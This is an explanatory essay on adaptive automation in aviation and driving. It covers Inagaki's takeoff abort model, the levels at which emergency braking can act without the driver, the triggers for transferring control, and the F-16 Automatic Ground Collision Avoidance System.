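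Inagaki gives the computer authority near V1 on the condition that the pilot may hesitate because they cannot tell whether the engine is faulty. In the reconstruction, the machine has an advantage whenever $q$ is above zero, even if the pilot never hesitates. Hesitation increases that advantage only when the pilot is trustful.

The distrustful pilot does at least as well as the trustful one in every phase. This result applies to late aborts on a runway and doesn't justify distrusting warnings in general. A pilot near V1 who doubts an engine alert and carries on is usually doing the right thing. But a pilot who doubts a terrain warning and carries on may fly into the ground, as crews who ignored correct warnings have done.

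Inagaki concludes that the pilot and the machine should trade authority over the go/no-go decision as the situation changes, and that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. Under this approach, which he calls situation-adaptive autonomy, the machine can raise its own level of automation and take the decision when the situation requires it.

The pilot would struggle to decide on the handover during the emergency. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse, who observed in 1988 that a person with the resources to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. But a pilot could arm the system before takeoff, as pilots did with automatic propeller feathering. The model is an argument against the strict reading of human-centred automation, but not against delegating the decision in advance.

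### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the loss is 5 units for an unnecessary abort, 10 for an emergency landing and 100 for an overrun. When the engine has failed, the pilot judges the alert correct 80% of the time, judges it false 5% of the time and hesitates 15% of the time. When the engine is working, the pilot judges the alert correct 30% of the time, judges it false 40% of the time and hesitates 30% of the time. If it is too late to stop, a pilot who believes the engine has failed still tries to stop with probability $q = 0.05$. All these numbers are invented. The table shows the resulting expected losses with a good sensor and with a poor one.

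| When the alert sounds | Alerts that are correct | Machine | Trustful pilot | Distrustful pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: far below V1 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| | 10% | 4.50 | 2.70 | 1.35 |
| Phase 2: a prompt pilot can still stop | 90% | 0.50 | 2.71 | 1.95 |
| | 10% | 4.50 | 2.97 | 1.55 |
| Phase 3: only the machine can still stop | 90% | 0.50 | 13.15 | 12.39 |
| | 10% | 4.50 | 4.13 | 2.71 |
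| Phase 4: nobody can stop in time | 90% | 9.00 | 13.15 | 12.39 |
| | 10% | 1.00 | 4.13 | 2.71 |

With either sensor, both pilots do better than the machine far below V1, and the machine does better than both pilots in Phase 4. In Phases 2 and 3, the result depends on the sensor. The machine does better if 90% of alerts are correct, and both pilots do better if only 10% are.

With these numbers, the machine does better than the distrustful pilot in Phase 2 only if more than about 64% of alerts are correct. In Phase 3 the threshold falls to about 20%. The less time the pilot has, the less reliable the machine needs to be to outperform the pilot, because an unnecessary abort does little harm compared with the overruns the machine prevents.

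The gap in Phase 4 comes from a small number of very serious errors. With the good sensor, after more than 96% of alerts, the distrustful pilot continues the takeoff, as the machine would. The remaining 3.75% end in an overrun and account for the whole gap. A pilot could go a whole career without making this error and reasonably conclude that the machine is of no benefit.

### Telling the pilot to go

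In Phase 4, the machine's advantage over the distrustful pilot is

$$L_{DP} - L_{AS} = q\,[\,pc(O-G) + (1-p)c'O\,]$$

This whole expression is multiplied by $q$, the chance that a pilot who believes the engine has failed tries to stop too late. If $q$ were zero, the pilots' losses would both fall to $pG$, the same as the machine's.

Inagaki concludes from his model that if designers want to keep the pilot in authority at all times, the cockpit display should say "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure". The computer then compares the speed with V1, and the pilot no longer has to interpret the alert. A pilot who sees "Go" can continue without working out whether the engine has failed. In the model, this makes all three losses equal in Phase 4, so taking authority away from the pilot in that phase would not reduce the expected loss.

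The equality holds only if the pilot always obeys the message. If the display reduces $q$ from one in twenty to one in a hundred, the machine still has an advantage of 0.68 units in the example, down from 3.39.

The pilot can still disobey the display, but the model equalises the losses only if the pilot never does. On the ten-step scale, the display's instruction is still only a recommendation, and the human remains in command even under the strict reading, although in practice the computer has made the decision.

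Cockpit designers already influence the pilot's decision about whether to abort a takeoff by withholding information. Inagaki explains that if an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after V1, and the master warning lights are also off until then. The pilot keeps full authority to abort but doesn't get an alarm that might prompt them to do so when they shouldn't.

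A direct instruction can go out of date. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, call such messages "time-fragile". "Abort" may be correct when it appears just below V1 and wrong by the time the pilot reaches for the throttles. "Go" does not expire in this way, because an aircraft past V1 cannot regain the runway it has used. In their experimental work, "Go" or "Abort" worked better than an "Engine Failure" caution. But they argued that time-fragility might affect pilots' trust in the automation and their self-confidence, and they proposed a display that shows how long the advice remains valid.

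### The simulator experiment

In a 1999 experiment, Inagaki, Takae and Moray also tested whether a better display was enough. Using a simulator of a two-engine aircraft, they varied the phase in which the alert came, the display design and who had authority. In the manual mode, the human had full authority over the decision and the controls. In the situation-adaptive mode, the computer could take over and continue the takeoff when it judged that the human could not begin stopping the aircraft before V1.

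According to Inagaki, the "Go" or "Abort" message helped people decide correctly, but some overruns still occurred in the manual mode, while none occurred in the situation-adaptive mode. Inagaki adds that the improved display alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority did.

This supports the idea that $q$ stays above zero when people receive an explicit instruction. Some of the overruns may have happened because an "Abort" message expired before the participant acted, or because the participant misread or disobeyed a "Go". Inagaki's summaries do not separate these causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. A countdown to V1 might help with an expired message but would do little for a pilot who disobeys a valid one.

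The experiment is weaker evidence for the size of the benefit. Inagaki's 2003 and 2005 accounts do not give the number of participants, the number of overruns or whether the participants were airline pilots. Zero overruns is hard to interpret without the number of runs. After 100 runs with no overrun, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

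The design also partly explains why there were no overruns. The computer took over only when it was too late to stop, so an overrun could have happened only if the computer had mistimed the takeover or failed to keep the takeoff going. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work in a simulator, but not how it would perform with a wrong value of V1 or an aircraft too damaged to fly.

Pilots also might not accept being overruled. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, considered situation-adaptive autonomy necessary for safety but wrote that it was not obvious whether people would accept it. The model assumes that authority passes from one party to the other without conflict or delay. If a pilot tried to stop while the computer tried to continue, the delay could lead to a worse result than either would have produced alone.

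### How much depends on the assumptions

The sensor's reliability matters most in the middle phases, and it is easy to overestimate. Suppose an engine fails near V1 on one takeoff in 100,000 and the sensor always detects it. For 90% of alerts to be correct, the sensor can give a false alert on no more than one takeoff in 900,000. If it gives a false alert on one takeoff in 11,000, which still seems very rare, only about 10% of its alerts are correct. Because real failures are so rare, a small increase in false alerts can change whether the pilot or the machine should decide.

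Designers could require stronger evidence before the sensor sounds the alert, which would reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real faults. Inagaki describes this trade-off for warning systems in general. During a takeoff, the delay moves the alert closer to V1. A more reliable alert may therefore arrive in Phase 3, too late for the pilot to stop, when a less reliable one would have arrived in Phase 2.

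In Phase 4, false engine alerts do not affect the ordering, since the machine continues the takeoff whether or not the engine has failed. But it must correctly detect that it has reached Phase 4, which requires an accurate speed measurement and the right value of V1. That value depends partly on the aircraft's weight. If someone enters the wrong weight, a computer with perfect engine sensors could continue when the aircraft still has enough runway to stop, or abort when it no longer does. Inagaki lists hardware failures, software errors and inappropriate data as reasons why a computer with authority may fail. He points out that operators may then have to watch it constantly on top of their other work, which would be especially unwelcome during a takeoff.

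The exact losses matter less in Phase 4 than in Phases 2 and 3. The loss from an unnecessary abort no longer affects the result, and the machine keeps its advantage as long as an overrun is worse than an emergency landing. That is normally true, because V1 takes account of whether the aircraft can lift off safely with one engine failed. It may not be true where high ground lies beyond the runway and the aircraft can barely climb, or where an overrun would end harmlessly in a flat field. In Phases 2 and 3, someone has to assign numerical losses to a hard stop, an emergency landing and a possible fatal accident before the model can produce a result.

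The Phase 1 result depends on the pilot noticing, while there is still time to stop, that a dismissed alert was correct. If pilots often failed to notice, the machine's policy of aborting after every alert would compare more favourably. The assumption seems reasonable for an actual loss of thrust, which is probably hard to miss for long on a two-engine aircraft, but a partial failure might be less obvious.

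The most serious limit on the argument for machine authority is that the model covers only engine failure. The rule to continue after V1 assumes that the aircraft can fly, but a bird strike may damage both engines, or an explosion in one engine may damage the controls. The pilot might then do better to brake and overrun the runway at reduced speed than to take off in an aircraft that will crash.

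Even a small chance of this can change the result. In the earlier example with the good sensor, the machine's advantage over the distrustful pilot in Phase 4 was 3.39 units per alert. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that some of these alerts involve an aircraft that cannot fly. Taking off in it results in a loss of 1,000 units, but the pilot recognises the danger half the time and stops, with the loss assigned to an overrun. If this happened in more than about one alert in 134, the pilot would have the lower expected loss overall.

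The assumption that a pilot could recognise the danger within a second or two half the time is generous. A machine could also check the thrust of the other engine before forcing the takeoff to continue, which would remove some of the worst cases. It would still miss any damage it had no sensor for, which the pilot might feel through the controls.

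## Approval, veto or announcement: how the machine can take over

Designers who let a machine act in an emergency have to decide how much control the operator has before it acts. The machine can ask for approval (level 5 on the ten-step scale), allow a limited time for a veto (level 6), or act and then report what it has done (level 7). In 1997, Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and Neville Moray added level 6.5, at which the machine acts immediately and tells the operator what it is doing. Inagaki explains that they wanted a level for actions that are essential to safety but might confuse an operator who got no explanation.

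The levels differ most when the operator does not answer. Silence counts as refusal at level 5 and as consent at level 6, and at levels 6.5 and 7 it makes no difference.

### A silent driver at four levels

Suppose a car with adaptive cruise control is following another at 100 km/h when the car ahead brakes hard, at 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²). Inagaki and Furukawa (2004), in *Computer Simulation for the Design of Authority in the Adaptive Cruise Control*, assumed that the system starts ordinary braking at 0.2 g half a second later and takes another second to detect that this is not enough. The system also has an emergency brake that slows the car at 0.4 g.

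They considered an alert with no emergency braking (level 4) and three designs with emergency braking (levels 6, 6.5 and 7). A level 5 design would ask the driver's permission for emergency braking and continue ordinary braking until the driver agreed. For a driver who does nothing, the stopping-distance formula gives the following results under their assumptions.

| Level | What the system does once ordinary braking is not enough | Result if following 50 m behind | Result if following 80 m behind |
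|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Asks permission for emergency braking | Hits the car ahead at about 51 km/h | Hits it at about 40 km/h |
| 6 | Sounds an alert, waits 2 s, then uses the emergency brake | Hits it at about 11 km/h | Stops 29 m short |
| 6.5 | Sounds an alert and uses the emergency brake at once | Stops 23 m short | Stops 53 m short |
| 7 | Uses the emergency brake at once and tells the driver afterwards | Stops 23 m short | Stops 53 m short |

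If the driver doesn't respond, level 5 gives the same result as an alert alone. It offers little to a driver who responds, because approving the braking takes about as long as pressing the pedal. In the simulation, the driver can also brake harder than the system, at 0.5 g. Level 5 makes more sense for work that takes much longer to carry out than to approve, such as a long sequence of valve operations.

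At 50 m, the level 6 car is about 1.1 m short of the distance it needs. Waiting 1.8 s instead of 2 s would have prevented the collision. Inagaki and Furukawa considered cutting the wait to 1 s, but questioned whether anyone could hear an alert, understand it and act on it in that time.

The car stops in the same place at levels 6.5 and 7, so the levels differ only in what the driver knows while it is braking. Inagaki and Furukawa left level 7 out of the simulation because they thought the driver might not understand what was happening. Their concern is plausible, since a confused driver might steer or accelerate at the wrong moment, but their simulation did not test it.

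### How often the simulated cars crashed

Each simulated trip consisted of 50 or 100 ordinary slowdowns followed by one emergency. The driver's vigilance fell one level after ten smooth slowdowns in a row and rose one level after a slowdown that brought the car uncomfortably close to the car ahead. A driver who reached the lowest level stayed there and ignored the emergency alert. A few drivers panicked and did nothing useful.

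The table shows how many of 5,000 trips ended in a collision when each trip had 100 slowdowns, of which 10% were alarming.

| Design | Collisions at 80 m | Collisions at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4: alert only | 1,300 | 1,478 |
| Level 6: alert, then automatic braking after 2 s | 0 | 1,280 |
| Level 6.5: alert and automatic braking together | 0 | 0 |

At 80 m, automatic braking prevented every collision. At 50 m, level 6 seems only slightly better than an alert alone, but its collisions were probably much less severe. The 1,280 collisions at level 6 match the number of drivers who never braked, 1,218 from inattention and 62 from panic. By the earlier calculation, these drivers would have hit the car ahead at about 11 km/h, compared with about 51 km/h with an alert alone.

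Level 6 can also lead to more collisions than an alert alone if automatic braking makes drivers careless. Inagaki and Furukawa reran the level 4 design, assuming that drivers who must always brake for themselves stay vigilant longer, so that it takes 20 smooth slowdowns to lower their vigilance by a step. Collisions at 50 m fell from 1,478 to 19, compared with 1,280 for level 6 under the original assumption. When they assumed that drivers with level 6 also stay vigilant longer, its collisions fell to 4.

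The driver's vigilance therefore made far more difference at this distance than the choice between levels 4 and 6. But the researchers chose how quickly vigilance would fade, so the simulation cannot show how much automatic braking reduces real drivers' vigilance. Some of its assumptions are also extreme. When none of the 100 slowdowns was alarming and ten smooth ones were enough to lower vigilance, all 5,000 simulated drivers ended up ignoring the alert. The students in the driving simulator experiment by Inagaki and colleagues came to rely on their alerts but still braked an average of 1.29 s after an alert sounded.

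Level 6.5 had no collisions in any condition tested, but the simulation was favourable to it because the emergency brake could always stop the car without the driver's help and every emergency was real. A real system will sometimes brake hard for no reason, and the car behind may run into the braking car. Level 6 gives the driver 2 s to prevent unnecessary braking, while level 6.5 brakes without giving the driver that chance. As in the middle phases of the takeoff model, the better design depends on how often the machine is wrong.

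### A slower emergency

Allowing a veto does less harm when the emergency allows more time. Inagaki, Furukawa and another colleague simulated the response to a steam generator tube rupture, in which a broken tube in a pressurised-water reactor lets radioactive coolant leak into the steam circuit. The emergency procedure has seven steps. One task is to stop the flow in a particular pipe, which means sending a command to close a valve, operating the valve and checking its state.

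Inagaki reports a comparison of levels 5 (approval), 6 (veto) and 7 (announcement) that varied the reliability of both the operators and the automation. Level 6 had the shortest expected completion time, while level 7 put the least mental workload on the operators. Level 6 was probably faster than level 5 because the automation did not have to wait indefinitely for approval. The reason it was also faster than level 7 is less clear, but the veto may have let operators stop wrong actions that they would otherwise have had to undo.

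The best level of automation may therefore depend on whether the operators are short of time or already overloaded. Inagaki and Furukawa cite a 2000 study by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh, on how people manage faults in time-critical tasks, as experimental support for shifting authority between human and machine as the situation changes.

### What triggers a transfer

Adaptive automation needs a rule for when to move functions between human and machine. The trigger can be a critical event, a measurement of the operator or a prediction from a model of the operator.

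A critical event is the simplest trigger for a machine to take over, because it needs only a definition of the event and a way to detect it. Aegis, a combat system for warships, has a manual mode, a mode in which the weapon process is automatic but the operator must press the fire button, and a fully automatic mode for defending the ship when the operator may not have time to complete the necessary actions. Because an event trigger does not depend on the operator's condition, the machine may take over from someone who is coping well.

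The event can also be a contradiction between two settings. In 1995, a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, although its pilots had responded immediately to a ground proximity warning. They applied maximum thrust but did not retract the speed brakes they had extended to descend. Inagaki says a device that retracts the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. He argues that such a device would be reasonable because it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes together.

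A system can also measure the operator's workload or performance, for example from heart rate, pupil size or steering movements. This accounts for differences between people, since an event that overwhelms one operator may be easy for another. But some people dislike constant monitoring, and sensors can be expensive or react to unimportant fluctuations. Performance drops only after the operator has begun to need help, so it is a poor trigger in an emergency that lasts a few seconds.

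The machine can use measurements to return control as well as to take it. Inagaki gives the example of a lane-keeping system that detects that the driver has hardly steered for a while. The driver may be relying on it too much or may be drowsy, so the system decides to return the steering to him. At level 5 it offers to do so, and if he doesn't reply it keeps steering. At level 6 it gives him a few seconds to object and returns the steering if he is silent, even though he may be half asleep. At level 7 it tells him only after it has stopped steering. At level 8 it doesn't tell him, and he may find out when the car approaches the edge of the lane.

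In the braking example, the higher levels protect a driver who does not respond, but in this example they put him in danger. Designers therefore have to consider what the machine will do if the operator does not respond, and whether that is safe if he cannot.

A model of the operator could give earlier warning than a direct measurement. Some models compare the operator's actions with known plans to infer the operator's goal. Others treat tasks as customers in a queue, or predict when two tasks will compete for the same mental resource. In 1999, Kaber and Riley showed that worsening performance on a secondary task could be an early sign that the operator needed help with the main one. But accurate models are hard to build, and a machine with a poor one may take over unexpectedly.

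The level 6 emergency brake starts a countdown when the car ahead brakes hard, then checks whether the driver responds. A driver who brakes promptly keeps control, but the check takes 2 s.

Any of these triggers can also transfer control too often. In 1995, Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance.

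### Whether the operator should have to ask for help

Under a strict reading of human-centred automation, the operator would start any transfer of control to the machine. Rouse objected that an operator with enough attention to spare for instructing and monitoring an aid would probably not need it, so the machine may sometimes have to start the transfer itself.

His argument is strongest when asking for help is complicated. It is weaker when the operator only has to press a button, though an operator who has not noticed the emergency will not press it. In 1986, Revesman and Greenstein found a related trade-off in how operators and computers communicate. Telling the computer what they planned to do improved mutual understanding but could add to the operators' workload. A computer that predicted the operators' actions avoided this extra work, but Inagaki points out that a wrong prediction could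 cause an automation surprise.

In experiments, transfers started by the machine do not always give better results. In 1991, Hancock, Arthur and Caird gave people several tasks at once, including managing resources and tracking a target. Participants managed the resources more efficiently when they could decide for themselves whether to automate the tracking. Two years later, Hilburn and colleagues found that automation started by the computer without the operator's approval had a slight disadvantage compared with automation that needed approval.

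Other experiments support Rouse. Harris and colleagues found in 1994 that leaving the decision to the human could be less beneficial when workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly. In an earlier study of theirs, tired participants were less likely to switch on the automation even when they were supposed to use it.

These results are consistent if people choose well when they are alert and can see the work building up, but less well when they are tired or surprised. Emergencies usually take people by surprise, which is a reason to let the machine decide. But the people in these experiments were doing several laboratory tasks at once, not trying to prevent an accident within a few seconds.

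Whether people use automation also depends on their trust in it and their self-confidence, not just on how much help they need. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* reports an experiment in which a model based on these two factors and operators' individual biases explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in their use of three automatic controllers. An overconfident operator may therefore not ask for help, even when there is time.

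Researchers now call automation adaptable when the human chooses its level and adaptive when the machine does. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 empirical papers, mostly about cars and aircraft. Overall performance tended to be better with adaptive automation, but operators tended to understand the situation better and trust the system more when they chose the level themselves. Operators who had that choice also tended to use automation cautiously, and could realise too late that they needed help.

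The evidence is mixed and, as Saghafian and colleagues stress, depends heavily on the setting. One study found that operators felt less workload when they controlled the automation. Another, which combined operators' ratings with objective measurements, found less workload when the machine controlled it. Adaptive automation was effective for faults its designers had anticipated, but operators dealt better with unexpected ones.

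In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a US Army review, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) argue, much as Rouse does, that choosing the level of automation gives overtaxed pilots another task, which can be intrusive. They also recommend clear signals about when and why control shifts. In an emergency that lasts a few seconds, a machine may have time only for a brief announcement, as at level 6.5.

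### Trust in a machine that takes over

Even with an announcement, the operator may think that the machine is wrong. Itoh and colleagues found that people's trust in situation-adaptive autonomy fell when the automation made a mistake, but also when they disagreed with a correct decision. This is a particular problem in emergencies, because a person who has not seen the danger is likely to disagree with a machine that has detected it.

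Itoh and colleagues also examined safety actions that participants could not stop. Trust did not decline when the automation was completely reliable, but tended to fall when it was highly reliable yet imperfect. Since no real system is perfect, designers should expect automatic takeovers to reduce trust somewhat. Itoh and colleagues concluded that people are more likely to accept such automation if they understand the situation, which is a reason to prefer level 6.5 to level 7.

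Distrust affects safety differently at each level. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, found that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them slower to brake. This delay does the most harm when the system can only warn or ask for approval. At level 6, a distrustful driver might veto necessary braking. At levels 6.5 and 7, the machine brakes anyway, though a distrustful driver may switch it off before the next trip if the design allows.

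### Whether the scale is useful

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) rejects the single scale from human control to full automation used in these comparisons, because it implies that people must lose control as machines do more. He puts human control and automation on separate axes and argues that designers should usually aim for high levels of both, as in a surgical robot that helps a surgeon make more precise incisions.

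Shneiderman generally rejects the trade-off between automation and human control, but he accepts it for devices that must act quickly, such as airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers. He places these in a region of high automation and low human control because "there is no time for human intervention", and says they need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use.

Researchers use levels to predict how automation will affect people's performance, workload and awareness of the situation. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that these predictions have little support in complex workplaces. They found that only four of the 18 studies in a 2014 meta-analysis had used participants who were not students, and those four showed no clear pattern. In their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, more automation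 was associated with better awareness but had no clear effect on performance or workload.

They also report that some practitioners have stopped using levels of automation. Several airlines dropped rigid definitions because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic thrust and other systems in ways that do not fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful.

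Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, who defends levels of automation but accepts that the experimental results are inconsistent. By their account, Kaber finds levels handy and thinks researchers should be reluctant to discard them without a replacement. He wants more detailed models, and cites the adoption of a similar scale for automated driving as evidence that levels are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a theory that predicts poorly. They also point out that the driving scale excludes automatic emergency braking.

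Their objection is a good reason to doubt that the tube-rupture results for levels 6 and 7 would hold in another plant. It matters less for the braking example, where the results depend on when each system starts to brake and not on a general theory about levels. But even there, the level alone does not determine whether the car crashes. At 50 m, a level 6 system stops in time if it waits 1.8 s but not if it waits 2 s.

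## Systems that act when the human has not

Since 2014, the United States Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with software that takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not pulled up. Similar systems can now brake a car, fly an airliner out of the path of another, or land a small aircraft whose pilot has passed out. They differ in how long they wait before acting, how easily the operator can stop them, and who flies or drives afterwards.

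### Why warnings did not stop fighters hitting the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. Air Force Magazine attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Engineers had put six warning systems on the F-16, but Amy Burns, who managed the Air Force Research Laboratory's collision avoidance programme, told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned them too early.

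The Air Force had a working automatic system by the early 1990s but halted the programme. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports that Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, re-examined the data in 2003. The study he received counted accidents but omitted the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because the pilot was incapacitated or reacted too slowly. He also calculated that every dollar spent on the system would save $65 in replacement aircraft, and the Air Force approved the system.

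### Waiting until the pilot can no longer recover

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map, which the pilot loads before takeoff. It builds a profile of the highest ground ahead and continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency recovery. When that recovery path is about to meet the terrain, the system takes over. It therefore does not take over for a mountain straight ahead while the aircraft still has plenty of time to climb over it.

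*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) sets two conditions for the timing of an automatic recovery. The aircraft must use the strongest manoeuvre it is allowed to make, and its path must just touch a safety buffer at the point closest to the ground. A gentler recovery would have to start earlier, when the pilot might still be about to act.

A simplified calculation shows how late this is. If an aircraft dives at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$, then pulls up with a constant acceleration $a$ at right angles to its path, the height it loses before levelling off is

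$$h = \frac{v^2}{a}(1-\cos\gamma)$$

The F-16's automatic recovery pulls 5 g, of which roughly 4 g curves the flight path upward and the rest offsets gravity. According to Burns, the system activates when 0.25 to 0.8 s of reaction time remains, whereas test pilots did not want to go below about 1.5 s. The table applies these figures to an aircraft diving at 200 m/s (about 390 knots) and counts each reaction time back from the last moment when a recovery would still work.

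| Dive angle | Last height at which a 5 g pull works | Height at which the system acts | Height at which pilots pull up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 35 m | 50 to 75 m | 110 m |
| 30° | 135 m | 160 to 215 m | 285 m |
| 45° | 300 m | 335 to 410 m | 510 m |
| 60° | 510 m | 555 to 650 m | 770 m |

Real recoveries start higher, because the aircraft also has to roll level and build up to 5 g, and because of the buffer. But the table shows why the designers chose time over height as the trigger. A fixed trigger at 300 m would interrupt every shallow low pass and still be far too late in a 60° dive. (The F-22 programme nevertheless chose a preset altitude for its own version, which keeps the automatic recovery but does without terrain scanning.)

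To find the pilots' limit, the designers had them fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up when they reached their own comfort threshold (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The "nuisance budget" is the programme's term for the interval between this threshold and the last moment when recovery is still possible. Pilots do not regard an automatic recovery within this interval as premature.

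With about a second to act, the system can usually tell a pilot who is flying low on purpose from one who is in trouble, without any sensor on the pilot. An attentive pilot on an attack run will normally have pulled up already. One who is still diving with half a second left has either not noticed the danger or cannot act, and is unlikely to recover unaided in time, so the system takes away almost no useful authority by intervening. The takeoff model has a similar interval just before V1, when only the machine can still stop the aircraft, but the decision to stop depended heavily on an unreliable engine alert, whereas the position of a mountain is much easier to know.

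Before the system acts, two chevrons move towards each other on the pilot's head-up display and a warning sounds. Inagaki notes that the computer does not take over if the pilot then pulls up hard. Otherwise, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

### How much the pilot can override

Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so the early test team let them override the automatic recovery at any time, but testing changed their minds. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog, an engineer on the programme, as saying that a 0.3 s override could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. In the 45° dive above, the aircraft descends 42 m in 0.3 s if the pilot only pauses the recovery, and it loses more altitude if the pilot pushes the wrong way.

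The team therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during the recovery. The pilot could still pull harder, up to the limits of the wing, or end the recovery by pressing a paddle switch on the stick or pushing with 19 lb of force. This division seems sensible, since a disoriented pilot may roll the wrong way but can hardly do harm by pulling harder within limits. Stopping the recovery also takes a deliberate act, so a slumped or confused pilot is less likely to do it by accident. The first pilot the operational system saved did pull harder, reaching 7 g and levelling off higher than the automatic recovery would have.

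Auto GCAS acts without the pilot's approval, so the strict reading of human-centred automation forbids it, but the reading that requires only a right to override permits it. In practice, the override lets an alert pilot cancel an unwanted recovery. Pilots can also switch the system off in advance, and those who do so because of earlier unwanted recoveries lose its protection when they need it.

### Why avoiding the ground comes last

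Auto GCAS is built to prevent crashes, but avoiding collisions with the ground ranks last among its three requirements, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the detailed requirements under the first two headings. To do no harm, the system must not leave the aircraft uncontrollable or activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed. It must also stay inactive during aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could be disastrous, and when the aircraft is too slow for the recovery to work. To avoid interfering, it must not activate during landings, which resemble a slow collision with the ground.

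Under the ranking, the system should do nothing when its information is doubtful. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to an open-source version, explains that the system inhibits itself if it can't verify its attitude readings, since otherwise it might pull the aircraft into the ground. A wrong recovery creates a new danger, whereas doing nothing leaves pilots as safe as they would have been without the system, provided they fly as they did before. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots might use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground, or come to believe that the system will always save them. Such pilots lose part of the system's benefit and are in much more danger when it inhibits itself.

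The second requirement ranks above avoiding the ground because the system can't save pilots who have switched it off. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, who said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because its recovery was the wings-level pull they had been trained to make themselves. These pilots had seen the system work repeatedly and knew it far better than a squadron pilot would, so their trust is weak evidence about other pilots' trust.

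The ranking reduces protection somewhat. The designers aimed to prevent 98% of the ground collisions in the historical record. A system that acted earlier and in more conditions might prevent some of the other 2%, but it would also interrupt more low flying.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor, in another F-16, repeatedly radioed "Two recover". Airman Magazine says he was less than four seconds from death when the aircraft automatically rolled upright and pulled up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, he regained consciousness during the recovery and added to the pull. The instructor saw the danger and gave the right order, but the student was unconscious and no one else could carry it out.

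The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. The laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force had predicted that the system would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16, a figure it passed within six years. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and technicians were still servicing the F-16 version in March 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

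Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system, and people can disagree. Between 2016 and 2021 the F-22's version activated in three incidents. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that Lockheed Martin considered one of them a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three. A fall in the crash rate would be better evidence, because it doesn't depend on guessing what the pilot was about to do. The FAA VAIL Project says that F-16s had gone more than eight years without such a crash since receiving the system, but it gives no flying hours or accident records to support this.

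Figures for unwanted activations are much harder to find. In development, the laboratory made 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and recorded no failures, but the testers provoked those recoveries, so they are weak evidence of how often the system would interrupt ordinary flying. To illustrate with invented figures, if 600 F-16s each flew 200 hours a year and had one unwanted recovery every 1,000 hours, they would have 120 unwanted recoveries a year and about two saves. Even at this ratio the system could be worth having, because an unnecessary climb usually only spoils an attack run, while a missed one destroys the aircraft and kills its pilot.

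### When nobody can take the controls back

Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft is safe, which works only if the pilot can take it. A pilot who blacks out in a hard turn usually recovers quickly, but one who has had a stroke or is short of oxygen may not.

Designers of civilian versions must address this problem. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration, proposes a version for small private aircraft that works through the existing autopilot. Once the danger has passed, the autopilot could stay on until the pilot disconnects it, switch off and return control to the pilot, or resume what it was doing before. Only the first option protects an unconscious pilot who had been flying by hand.

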